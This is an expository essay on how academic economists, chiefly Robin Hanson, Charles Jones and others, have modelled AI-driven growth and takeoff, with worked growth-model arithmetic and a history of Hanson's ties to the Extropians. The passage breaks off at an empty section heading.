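# Academic economists on AI takeoff and AI risk

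## The growth economics behind the cases

Growth economics studies why countries become richer over decades and centuries, and what determines the pace. Since the late 1990s, a small number of academic economists have applied it to artificial intelligence, asking what would happen to output, wages and human survival if machines could do the work people do now. Much of their writing is relevant to AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it would last and how many actors would share in it. A few economists have also written about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

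The economics behind this work rests on a handful of concepts, most of them older than the personal computer. Readers need some familiarity with them to judge the common criticism that the work comes from Silicon Valley and not from economics.

### Output, capital and productivity

A production function is a formula that turns an economy's inputs into its output. The best-known one, the Cobb–Douglas function, is

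Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is a year's output, K is capital (machines, buildings, roads), L is labour and A is the level of technology. Take α to be one third. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling the machines alone raises it by only 26%, because the same workers now have to spread themselves over twice as many machines.

The exponent α is also capital's share of income. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, explains in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* that in a competitive economy each input earns what its last unit adds to output, so the exponents equal the inputs' shares of income. Out of every $100 of output, the owners of capital receive about $33 and workers about $67.

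Saving adds capital, but it cannot by itself keep an economy with a fixed workforce growing. Suppose an economy has $300 of capital and $100 of output, saves 20% of its output, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. In the first year it adds $20 of capital and loses $15, so it grows. But each additional machine adds less output than the one before, while wear rises in proportion to the number of machines, so growth stops once capital reaches about $462 and output about $115.

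Better technology can sustain growth. Economists measure it as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. If labour grows by 1%, capital by 3% and output by 3%, labour and capital account for 1.67 points of the growth (two thirds of 1 plus one third of 3), and TFP accounts for the other 1.33. Charles Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford, does a fuller version of this sum for the United States in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). Income per person there has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and he attributes 0.5 points of that to more schooling, 0.2 to a larger fraction of people in work, and 1.3 to TFP.

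A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time, the number of years an economy takes to double in size. When growth is slow, the doubling time is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. At 2% a year, an economy doubles about every 35 years.

### Substitutes, weak links and the Baumol effect

Economists disagree about AI mostly because they disagree about how well machines can substitute for people. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If robots become 1% cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using 2% more robots per worker, the elasticity is 2. If firms use only 0.5% more, it is 0.5.

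The difference looks small and is enormous. Take an economy that makes one unit of output from one unit of machines and one of labour, with the two weighted equally. Hold labour fixed and multiply the machines:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the machines | Output with 10,000 times the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

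When the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines is below one, both inputs are essential, and output cannot exceed 2, however many machines are added. Labour is then a weak link, an essential input that limits total output. If the elasticity is above one, adding machines alone can sustain growth.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They hold that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is not above one in today's economy, and their central question is whether and when AI will raise it. Their extreme case is a machine that does everything a worker does, including building more machines. A shortage of workers then no longer limits growth through saving, so the stock of machines grows exponentially even if technology stands still, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Scarce land and other natural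 resources would slow this down, though perhaps not by much. If resources earn 5% of income, full automation raises the capital share from 33% to 95%. In this model, steady growth equals the growth of technology divided by one minus the capital share, so technology that improves by 1% a year gives annual growth of about 1.5% before automation and 20% after it.

Substitution also matters on the buyers' side. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that sectors where productivity barely improves tend to take a growing share of spending, which holds back overall growth. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, illustrates this Baumol effect with an economy that makes only information and handicrafts. If productivity rises by 10% a year in information and 1% in handicrafts, overall growth is 5.5% while people spend equally on both. But information keeps getting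 cheaper, and if the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is below one, people do not buy enough extra information to make up for its lower price, so handicrafts take a growing share of their budgets. When that share reaches 90%, growth has fallen to 1.9%, and it keeps falling toward 1% even though information productivity still rises by 10% a year.

### The idea equation

So far technology has improved by assumption. In the influential models of the early 1990s, above all Paul Romer's, it improves because people do research, and more researchers mean a faster rate of growth. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial economies contradicts that prediction, and proposed a modified model. Its central equation, in the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is

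Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Ȧ (read "A-dot") is the amount of new ideas that a year of research adds, not the percentage increase. A is the stock of ideas already found, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they find if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5.

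β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares research to a fishing pond in which each catch leaves fewer fish. Past discoveries can also help, since researchers stand on the shoulders of earlier ones, and the exponent 1−β is the net result of the two effects. When β is below one, a larger stock of ideas makes the next idea easier to find. When β is above one, the pond wins.

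Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). The larger β is, the more research it takes to keep that rate steady as A grows. Jones puts β at about 3 for the American economy as a whole, taking λ as 1, so each time the stock of ideas doubles, the country needs eight times as many researchers (2 × 2 × 2) to keep the same rate of progress. β is much lower for computer chips, at about 0.2, but doubling the density of a chip still took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period he covers as in the early 1970s.

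As ideas get harder to find, technology can keep improving at a constant percentage rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. In the long run, ideas grow at a rate of λ × n ÷ β, where λ measures how strongly research output responds to the number of researchers, n is the growth rate of the population that supplies them, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If n is 1%, λ is 1 and β is 3, ideas grow by a third of a per cent a year. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous because research inside the model drives growth, but the supply of researchers depends on population growth, which comes from outside it. American growth has been well above this rate, and Jones attributes most of the excess to changes that can't continue forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people working in research.

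In this theory, growth fades if the number of researchers stops rising. A machine that can do research therefore affects growth very differently from one that can lay bricks, because it adds to L, the number of researchers, even if the population doesn't grow.

### Exponential growth and infinity in finite time

A general way to write a feedback loop is Ȧ = k × A^r, where A is the level of technology, Ȧ is its rate of change, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly technology feeds its own improvement. At r = 1, growth is exponential. An economy that doubles in ten years doubles again in the next ten, and after a century is 1,024 times its original size. At r = 2, the growth rate rises in proportion to size. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes five and the third two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. For any r above 1, output reaches infinity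 at a finite date, which is an economic singularity in the strict sense.

Explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising, need not reach infinity in finite time. In Ord's example, Ȧ = A × log A, doubling times keep shrinking, but only roughly as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series has no limit, so the economy never reaches infinity. Models that raise A to a fixed power cannot produce this case between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. If a model has a singularity, something the model leaves out must start to govern growth before that date.

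In the idea equation, if the researchers are programs and better technology gives proportionally more research labour from the same computers, L rises in proportion to A and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. With computing power held constant, growth then reaches infinity in finite time whenever λ exceeds β. Within this model, whether the growth in research labour outpaces the rising difficulty of finding ideas therefore depends on two measurable numbers.

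### Economists on machines before Silicon Valley

The worry that machines might replace labour is much older than the mathematics. David Ricardo had long taught that labour-saving machinery benefits every class, but he withdrew that view as far as workers were concerned in a chapter added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821.

Ricardo's example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce food and necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 of profit. One year the capitalist has half the men build a machine instead, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of food and necessaries. He is as rich as before and still takes his £2,000, so he has no reason to hold back, but only £5,500 is left for wages, down from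 £13,000. Ricardo expected later savings to re-employ some of the men, and he opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then move abroad.

John Maynard Keynes named the problem of "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He defined it as unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought that within a lifetime farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the usual human effort, and he expected the lasting difficulty to be what people would do with their leisure.

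Herbert Simon, a leading economist and a founder of AI research, went further in *The Shape of Automation* (1965). He believed, as Nordhaus quotes him, that within his own time "computers will be able to do anything a man can do", yet he foresaw only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus finds the two beliefs hard to reconcile, and the models above suggest why. A machine that can do any human job is a near-perfect substitute for labour, so capital can keep growing without more workers. Simon's productivity forecast could still hold if such machines stayed expensive or if some other input remained scarce. Hanson notes that Wassily Leontief also forecast, in 1982, that machines would eventually replace most human labour.

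Ricardo and Keynes wrote before electronic computers existed, and Simon wrote before the name "Silicon Valley" was in use. Leontief wrote after the name came into use, but before the Valley's futurists began meeting on mailing lists.

All four economists asked what happens to workers when machines take their jobs, but none asked about takeoff, which could follow if one of those jobs is improving the machines. The classic statement of that idea is a 1965 article by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Fifty years later, Nordhaus found remarkably little on the subject in modern macroeconomics and named computer scientists as its most prominent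 exponents.

### What it would mean to depend on the Valley

"Valley culture" is shorthand for the techno-optimist and libertarian outlook of Silicon Valley and its mailing lists, funders and firms, including the Extropians, a futurist group of the 1990s. According to the charge, belief in a coming takeoff developed there among people whose money and standing depended on AI being momentous, and economists who model takeoff have merely put that belief into equations. If the charge is right, the belief could still be true, but agreement among these economists would be weaker evidence for it, because ten economists who reach a conclusion independently support it far better than ten who took the same premise from the same mailing list.

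Research can depend on Valley culture for its question, its method, its funding or its audience. It can depend on that culture in one of these ways and not the others. The method behind the idea equation, for example, did not come from the Valley. Jones built the equation to explain why growth had not risen along with research. Edmund Phelps in 1966 and Nordhaus in 1969 had already derived its main result, that long-run growth in income per person comes from population growth. Jones recounts that Nordhaus called this a "peculiar result" at the time.

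Jones's lecture *The past and future of economic growth* (2021) was part of a series that Oxford's economics department set up with the Global Priorities Institute, a centre for research on how to do as much good as possible. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has put large sums into work on AI risk, recommended the paper behind the lecture to lay readers. In *One Cold Link*, he wrote that its ideas were very important, if true, for the long-run future of the economy. This audience came to Jones's work a quarter of a century after the equation and cannot have shaped it, though an audience may well influence what an economist works on next.

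## Robin Hanson's models of growth with machine intelligence

Robin Hanson used ordinary economic tools in two papers he wrote on AI takeoff in 1998, although he is the economist whose work on the subject was most likely to come out of Valley culture. He was already publishing in the Extropians' magazine in 1994. In one of the 1998 papers he adds machine workers to a textbook growth model, and in the other he looks for a pattern in two million years of world output.

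### Why wages rise first and fall later

Hanson starts *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* from the Cobb–Douglas function, with a separate term for computers:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

M stands for ordinary computers and K for all other capital, including education. Computers get their own term because their price falls much faster than other prices. L is labour, which can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. To prevent runaway growth, Hanson assumes that the exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

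At first only people supply labour. Ordinary computers make their work more valuable, and wages grow in step with output per person.

A machine worker is worth building if it can earn enough to cover the interest on its price plus the expected fall in that price. A computer loses value while it is in use because next year's model will be cheaper. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. A machine that costs $1,000 then has to earn $447 a year. If a job pays $50,000 a year, a machine that can do it becomes worth building when its price drops to about $112,000.

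From then on, investors keep adding machine workers as long as the machines earn more than they cost, and this competition makes human wages fall with the price of a machine. Two years later, the machine costs $56,000 and the job pays $25,000. Wages keep halving every two years as long as computer prices do, and could fall below what a person needs to live on.

Human incomes need not fall when wages do. Total output grows much faster once machines supply the labour, so if people keep a constant fraction of all capital, including machine workers, their income grows as fast as the economy. Hanson assumes this constant fraction rather than deriving it. The model also leaves out differences in ownership between people, and a worker with no capital would lose their wage and have no capital income to replace it.

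### From 4.3% to 45% a year

In this model the economy settles into steady growth at the rate

g = (a + α × n + γ × p) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology, n the growth of the human population and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. The divisor reflects reinvestment. Extra output pays for extra capital and computers, which produce more output in turn, and this effect is stronger when a larger share of production comes from things people can buy.

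Hanson picks values he considers conservative: 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers, with population growing by 1.5% a year, technology by 1%, and computer prices halving every two years. Before machines replace anyone,

g = (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 2.07 ÷ 0.48 = 4.3% a year

Once machines can fill any job, labour is one more thing to buy at computer prices. Its 0.25 moves over to the computers' share, and human population growth drops out:

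g = (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 10.4 ÷ 0.23 = 45% a year

The number of machine workers grows even faster, by about 80% a year, because output per worker falls as quickly as wages do. Hanson compares this to Malthus's theory that the human population grows until each person has very little.

The tenfold jump depends heavily on the price trend. If computers stopped getting cheaper once they had taken over, the formula would give 1 ÷ 0.23, or 4.3%, the rate the economy started from. If their prices halved every ten years, it would give 12.5%. So Hanson's example mostly shows what happens when labour starts to get cheaper as fast as computers did in the 1990s. His other assumptions are as cautious as he claims. Raising the three shares by a fifth, with slower technology growth to keep the starting point the same, brings the doubling time below six months.

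Some jobs might stay human whatever machines can do. Customers may want a person to serve them, for example, because it shows status. Hanson lets such jobs keep a share of 0.05:

| Case | Human labour's share | Computers' share | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines in every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |
| Some human-only jobs | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |

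Growth slows only a little, but wages change a lot. Human workers now earn a fixed 5% of a fast-growing total, so their wages drop at first and then rise with the economy. The small effect on growth depends on the Cobb–Douglas function. With an elasticity of substitution below one, the human-only jobs would hold back growth more.

### Learning by doing

So far technology and computer prices have improved on a fixed schedule. Hanson also tries a version in which they improve with experience, so that technology rises with all past output and computer prices fall as people accumulate experience with computers. Growth then becomes

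g = α × n ÷ (1 − β − φ − γ ÷ (1 − ψ))

where φ and ψ measure how strongly experience improves technology and computers. As in Jones's semi-endogenous theory, steady growth depends on population growth. Hanson sets φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89, which reproduces the familiar 16-year doubling time.

The outcome is now extremely sensitive to automation. If human labour's share falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months, whereas on the fixed schedule it would drop only to 14 years. At 0.24, when machines have taken over only about 4% of labour's share, the divisor turns negative, so the model no longer has a steady growth rate and growth keeps accelerating.

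The reason is that ψ is 0.89, so each point of income that shifts from people to computers takes about nine points off the divisor, which was initially only 0.088. The result is too fragile to support a forecast, and Hanson sets this version aside in favour of the less dramatic one. It still shows how easily a standard growth model produces explosive growth when machines both do the work and improve by doing it.

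### Automation one job at a time

In the simple model, machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson replaces this with a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how large an advantage people have over computers. Machines do the jobs below a cutoff and people do the rest, and the cutoff rises as computers get cheaper. Each job makes the others more valuable, so a computer competes with the person whose job it takes but helps everyone who still has one. This fits the long record of machines raising wages.

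At the border between jobs done by people and jobs done by computers, a person and a computer are equally good value, so the human wage equals the cost of a computer times the human advantage in that job. Cheaper computers pull the wage down, but the border also moves into jobs where people have a larger advantage, which pushes the wage up. If that advantage has a ceiling, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If it has no ceiling and rises steeply enough in the last few jobs, wages can keep rising.

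In Hanson's model, computers could go from doing a quarter of jobs to doing three quarters in about four years. Suppose jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and the advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as one quarter of the way up. That advantage divided by the fraction of jobs people still hold rises in proportion to output per person divided by the cost of a computer. As computers go from a quarter of jobs to three quarters, the advantage triples and the human fraction falls to a third of its earlier level, so the first ratio rises ninefold. Over four years, computers become four times cheaper and output per person, growing at Hanson's assumed 22% a year, rises 2.2-fold, so the second ratio also rises about ninefold.

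The shift would take less than six years even with ordinary growth of 3%, so Hanson's use of 22% growth hardly matters, although it looks circular. The factor of three matters more, because if people's advantage varied a hundredfold between those two jobs, the shift would take over ten years even with 22% growth. Hanson offers no data on the true spread.

### History as a sequence of growth modes

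Hanson defended the hard-to-believe figure of 45% annual growth by arguing that economic history also suggests such an acceleration. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes the past as a few "growth modes", long eras of roughly steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before.

The data are 54 estimates of world output over two million years, mostly from the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998). Nobody measured output for nearly all of that time, so DeLong inferred it from population estimates. For the Stone Age, Hanson instead used figures from genetics, which suggest there were about 10,000 people two million years ago.

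In his 2000 revision, Hanson fits the series in two ways. One adds four exponentials. The other, which he prefers, combines three exponentials with an elasticity of substitution, so that a new mode can either displace the old one sharply or blend with it gradually.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, four added modes | Doubling time, three combined modes |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
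| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both fits miss the data by less than 2% on average. A single smooth curve of accelerating growth missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. In the preferred fit, farming replaced hunting abruptly, but the change from farming to industry was so slow that industry would not make up most of the economy until 2020. This makes sense because farming and hunting competed for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

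Hanson projects the next growth mode by assuming that it will differ from industry about as much as earlier modes differed from their predecessors. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He adds a third ratio by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as the mode before hunting. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-mode fit gives a range of 18 days to four years.

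### The projected date and what happened

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson cited the 1998 version of this work for a median prediction that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which means growing by 41% to 100% a year. In 2025 it was still growing by about 3%.

A median leaves half the probability for later dates, and Hanson warned of large uncertainty. But he published several other dates in those years, and they vary so much that together they predict almost nothing. When he announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends* in June 1998, he expected a possible transition within about 50 years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), published the same month, used the supply and demand for investment instead and put a fast growth mode about a century and a half away. The preferred fit in the 2000 revision gives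 1976, 1996 and 2072, and the first two had already passed.

Growth since 2000 is a harder test of Hanson's preferred fit. If industry's doubling time is 6.3 years and its slow takeover reached the halfway point in 2020, world growth should have been about 5% a year in 2000 and 5.5% by 2020. But world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, according to figures that David Roodman published with Open Philanthropy, which is growth of less than 4% a year. The world economy shows no sign of the six-year doubling time from which Hanson projected the next growth mode.

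Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The four-mode fit predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The preferred fit predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the arrival of industry 40 years too late. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than timing.

### Smooth acceleration instead of jumps

Other economists have seen the same history as one continuous process. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines two old ideas. The first is that each person has some chance of inventing something useful, so technology improves faster when there are more people. The second, from Malthus, is that for most of history better technology increased population rather than income per person. Together, these ideas imply that the growth rate of population rises in proportion to population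 itself, and a quantity that grows this way reaches infinity in finite time.

Kremer's estimates fit this loosely. World population was growing by 0.06% a year in the year 1, when it was 170 million, by 0.25% in 1500, when it was 425 million, and by 2% in 1960, when it was 3 billion. By 1980 growth had slowed to 1.8%, even though the population had reached 4.5 billion. Kremer attributes the slowdown to people eventually having fewer children as they get richer. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that technology and population had grown faster where the initial population was larger, which supports the mechanism without relying on the long-run trend in world population.

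In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) applied the idea to output instead of population and added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention changes the path that follows. Using estimates back to 10,000 BC, Roodman found that each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In the model's projections from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047.

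He interprets the projection of infinite output as a sign of instability, which could end in an economic boom or in collapse, not as a literal forecast. He also argues against the usual expectation of steady growth, because standard growth models almost never produce a constant growth rate when every input, including technology, depends on past output. Economists get a constant rate by assuming that something, such as population or technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model.

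Roodman's own checks count against a perfectly smooth curve. He fitted his model to history up to 1700 and simulated what might follow, and actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high given all earlier history, which is consistent with the industrial revolution being a real break. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Hanson's preferred fit also predicts faster growth than has occurred over that period.

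Dates predicted from smooth growth curves have done no better than Hanson's. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated, half in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020, according to Roodman's article for Open Philanthropy. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) puts the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years.

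### How much the evidence can bear

All of these curves depend on weak ancient data. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Better archaeological data, from methods such as radiocarbon dating, were if anything slightly at odds with steady acceleration. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution but thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as steady acceleration does. He is criticizing the smooth curve, but Hanson's farming mode depends on much the same population estimates, since it draws on DeLong, who used them too.

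In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to reveal much, but argued that this does not favour separate growth modes. Three exponentials need more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, and they fit very badly after 1500, where the data are best. He thought people take separate modes seriously mainly because they already think of farming and industry as revolutions.

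Hanson's projection also rests on very few cases. His data contain two transitions between economic modes, and the third comparison, with animal brains, isn't about economies. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, thinks Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess if the modes follow a regular pattern, but sees no strong reason why they should. Economists also dispute whether growth within each mode is exponential. Callum Jones, David López-Salido and Thomas Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that across countries and periods TFP has risen by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, so its growth rate slowly declines.

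Even if these objections are right, the growth rate of the world economy has risen greatly at least once, during a period for which the data are tolerable. Two centuries of fairly steady growth in the richest countries therefore do not show that it can't rise again. Karnofsky draws much the same conclusion, and adds that it holds whether past growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. This conclusion does not indicate when growth might accelerate again, and it offers little support for a doubling time of weeks.

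### The Age of Em

In the paper on growth modes, Hanson pointed to computers that could replace most human labour as a possible source of the next mode. He returned to the idea in a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he wrote that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, so that an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. The arithmetic is off, because 15 years divided by 60 to 250 is three weeks to three months. The result is close to a week only if one starts from the six-year doubling time, which the world never reached.

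Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) analyzes one form of machine intelligence in detail. An emulation, or em, is a computer simulation of a particular human brain that can do that person's work. Hanson had mentioned this route to machine intelligence in 1998, calling it "uploading". In the book, he assumes emulations are cheap and uses standard results from economics and other fields to consider what kind of society would follow.

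Its *Introduction* compares the change to the arrival of humans, farming and industry. After each one, those who adopted the new way of life quickly displaced those who kept to the old one. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson projected a transition that would come some time in the next century or so and take ten years or less. The economy would then double roughly every month for a year or two, until something else changed.

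Hanson also explains why emulations would speed up growth so much, arguing that each era had its own bottleneck. *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) explains that foragers could easily raise more children but struggled to find new sources of food, and that farming removed this limit by letting people settle and accumulate capital. In an industrial economy, factories can multiply quickly, but skilled workers take two decades to raise and train. Emulations would remove this limit because a firm that needs another engineer could copy one.

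The book also repeats Hanson's 1998 result on wages. Because anyone could copy a willing em, competition would drive em wages down to roughly the cost of the computer that runs the copy. Ordinary humans would live on whatever property they owned. These conclusions depend only on firms being able to copy workers cheaply, so they would apply equally to AI systems of other designs. Most of the book's account of em society would not carry over, because it assumes that ems have the minds and habits of the people they copy.

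## Hanson's ties to the Extropians, Silicon Valley and George Mason University

Hanson worked in Silicon Valley for nine years before he trained as an economist, and he first published his argument about copied minds and falling wages in the Extropians' magazine. Few academics who have modelled takeoff began with such close ties to Silicon Valley culture.

### From Chicago to Caltech

In the early 1980s, as a graduate student in physics and philosophy at the University of Chicago, Hanson read articles about Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules for finding new ideas. The press was predicting that AI would soon transform the economy. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Hanson recalls that he was young and naive enough to believe it. He had also read about hypertext, the method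 of linking documents that the web later used. In 1984 he left with two master's degrees and moved to Silicon Valley to work on AI and hypertext.

Hanson's online CV lists machine-learning research at Lockheed until 1989 and Bayesian statistics at NASA's Ames Research Center until 1993. He also consulted for Xanadu, a company building a hypertext system that would lead readers from a claim to the evidence against it. In the Overcoming Bias post *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market*, Hanson describes a betting market he helped set up among Xanadu's staff and says that Autodesk, a Californian software firm, owned the company at the time. He signed *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) as a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group in Palo Alto.

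Hanson felt that nobody took his ideas seriously because he had no doctorate. Wescott (2016) recounts in *Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?*, a Chronicle of Higher Education profile, that Hanson quit his job at 34, with two young children, to enter Caltech's social science programme. He studied under John Ledyard, an economist who designs and tests institutions such as auctions, and helped with experiments for NASA and the federal communications regulator. His dissertation covered product bans, informed voters, social insurance and persistent disagreement, but not AI.

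### The Extropians and the essay of 1994

Hanson joined the Extropians' mailing list in 1991, two years before he started at Caltech. In *Apology for an Old Email*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom remembers it as an unmoderated forum on science fiction, technology and society, with occasional good ideas and a lot of silly or offensive ones. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lists among its other members the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later Hanson's opponent in the 2008 debate.

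The group extended beyond Silicon Valley and was united more by outlook than by location. Its magazine, *Extropy*, had a Los Angeles address, and Bostrom posted from London. Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose forecasts many Extropians read, wrote *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

On his home page, Hanson declines to call himself an Extropian or to adopt any other "ism". He is, however, a customer of Alcor, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them. He estimates that a few hundred dollars a year buys him a better than 5% chance of living for thousands of subjective years.

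Extropy published *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) during Hanson's first year at Caltech. In the essay, a contract lawyer whose brain now runs on a computer must decide whether to let someone copy her. She is indifferent to having copies, so she agrees if the copy's life would be worth living. If lawyers earn more than the least she would accept, the copy can borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

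Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year, one lawyer would accept $20,000, and the loan to make a copy of her costs $30,000 a year. She keeps making copies until competition among them pushes the wage down to $50,000. Other lawyers could not protect their pay by refusing to be copied, because a few willing people can supply enough copies to meet demand. Over time, the workers who accept the least and value life even when it is hard come to make up most of the population.

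Hanson advised ordinary people to own capital, which in both the essay and his later model can make up for lost wages. He also advised governments to tax uploads rather than ban them, and researchers to speed up the technology's development so that the change would be less sudden.

The essay contains most of the reasoning about wages in Hanson's 1998 model of machine intelligence, but no growth equation. He announced that model, presented in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, to the Extropians' list on 30 September 1998. He wrote, "I finally did some formal economic analysis of the implications of machine intelligence", and added that it confirmed simple intuitions. He had announced his work on growth modes there in June. Hanson had discussed his question about machine workers with the Extropians for years before he put it into a model, so the question came from Valley culture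 in the broad sense that includes them.

Hanson also brought economic arguments to the Extropians list that many techno-optimists would not have welcomed. In 1997 Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, regretted that competition would force uploads to run their brains at unpleasantly high speeds. Hanson replied, in *Re: advantages of uploading* (1997), that farming had also been a worse life than nomadic herding by most accounts, with poorer food and harder work, but had spread because it supported far more people. In 1998 he edited a critical discussion of the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea of the singularity for Extropy.

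### What Hanson took from economics

The 1994 essay already relied on economics. Two of its seven references are articles in the *American Economic Review*, and a third is to work by Julian Simon, an economist who argued that a larger population produces more knowledge. One of the articles, *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* by Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart, supports Hanson's claim that evolution favours whatever values allow the largest population. In a footnote, Hanson uses a Cobb–Douglas function to explain why people still work long hours although they are far richer than their ancestors.

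Hanson's acknowledgments show a different set of influences. He thanks 22 people, including Moravec, Vinge, Finney, Extropy co-founder Max More and the libertarian economist David Friedman, and adds that many of the discussions took place on the list.

By 1998 the balance of Hanson's sources had shifted toward economists. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adapts the Solow–Swan model of saving and growth. Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published the model separately in 1956, and students of growth still learn it first. Seven of the 12 works Hanson cites are by economists, including Ricardo on machinery and Paul Samuelson's 1988 mathematical defence of Ricardo's conclusion. The version of Hanson's model in which technology improves with experience follows a book by Solow.

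Only two of the 12 works appeared in transhumanist publications: Hanson's own essay in Extropy and an article by Moravec in the Journal of Transhumanism. Hanson cites Moravec's estimate that cheap computers would match the power of the human brain around 2025, and calls it a coincidence that this was also his median date for faster growth. The model does not depend on the citation.

The steep fall in computer prices matters much more to the result. It came from the computer industry, but it was a measured trend rather than an Extropian belief, though Hanson had to assume it would continue.

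The other 1998 paper drew even less on the Extropians. Most of its data came from DeLong, who taught economics at Berkeley while Hanson held a fellowship there.

Hanson's method came from economics. An economist in the 1960s could have built his model of machine intelligence, yet Hanson found very little earlier research on the subject. He had spent years among people who thought machines would eventually do all human work, and he was willing to treat that as an ordinary assumption and calculate what followed.

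But economists had little chance to correct the result. Hanson's CV lists both growth papers as neither peer reviewed nor edited, though his work on prediction markets appeared in several refereed journals.

### Who paid for the 1998 papers

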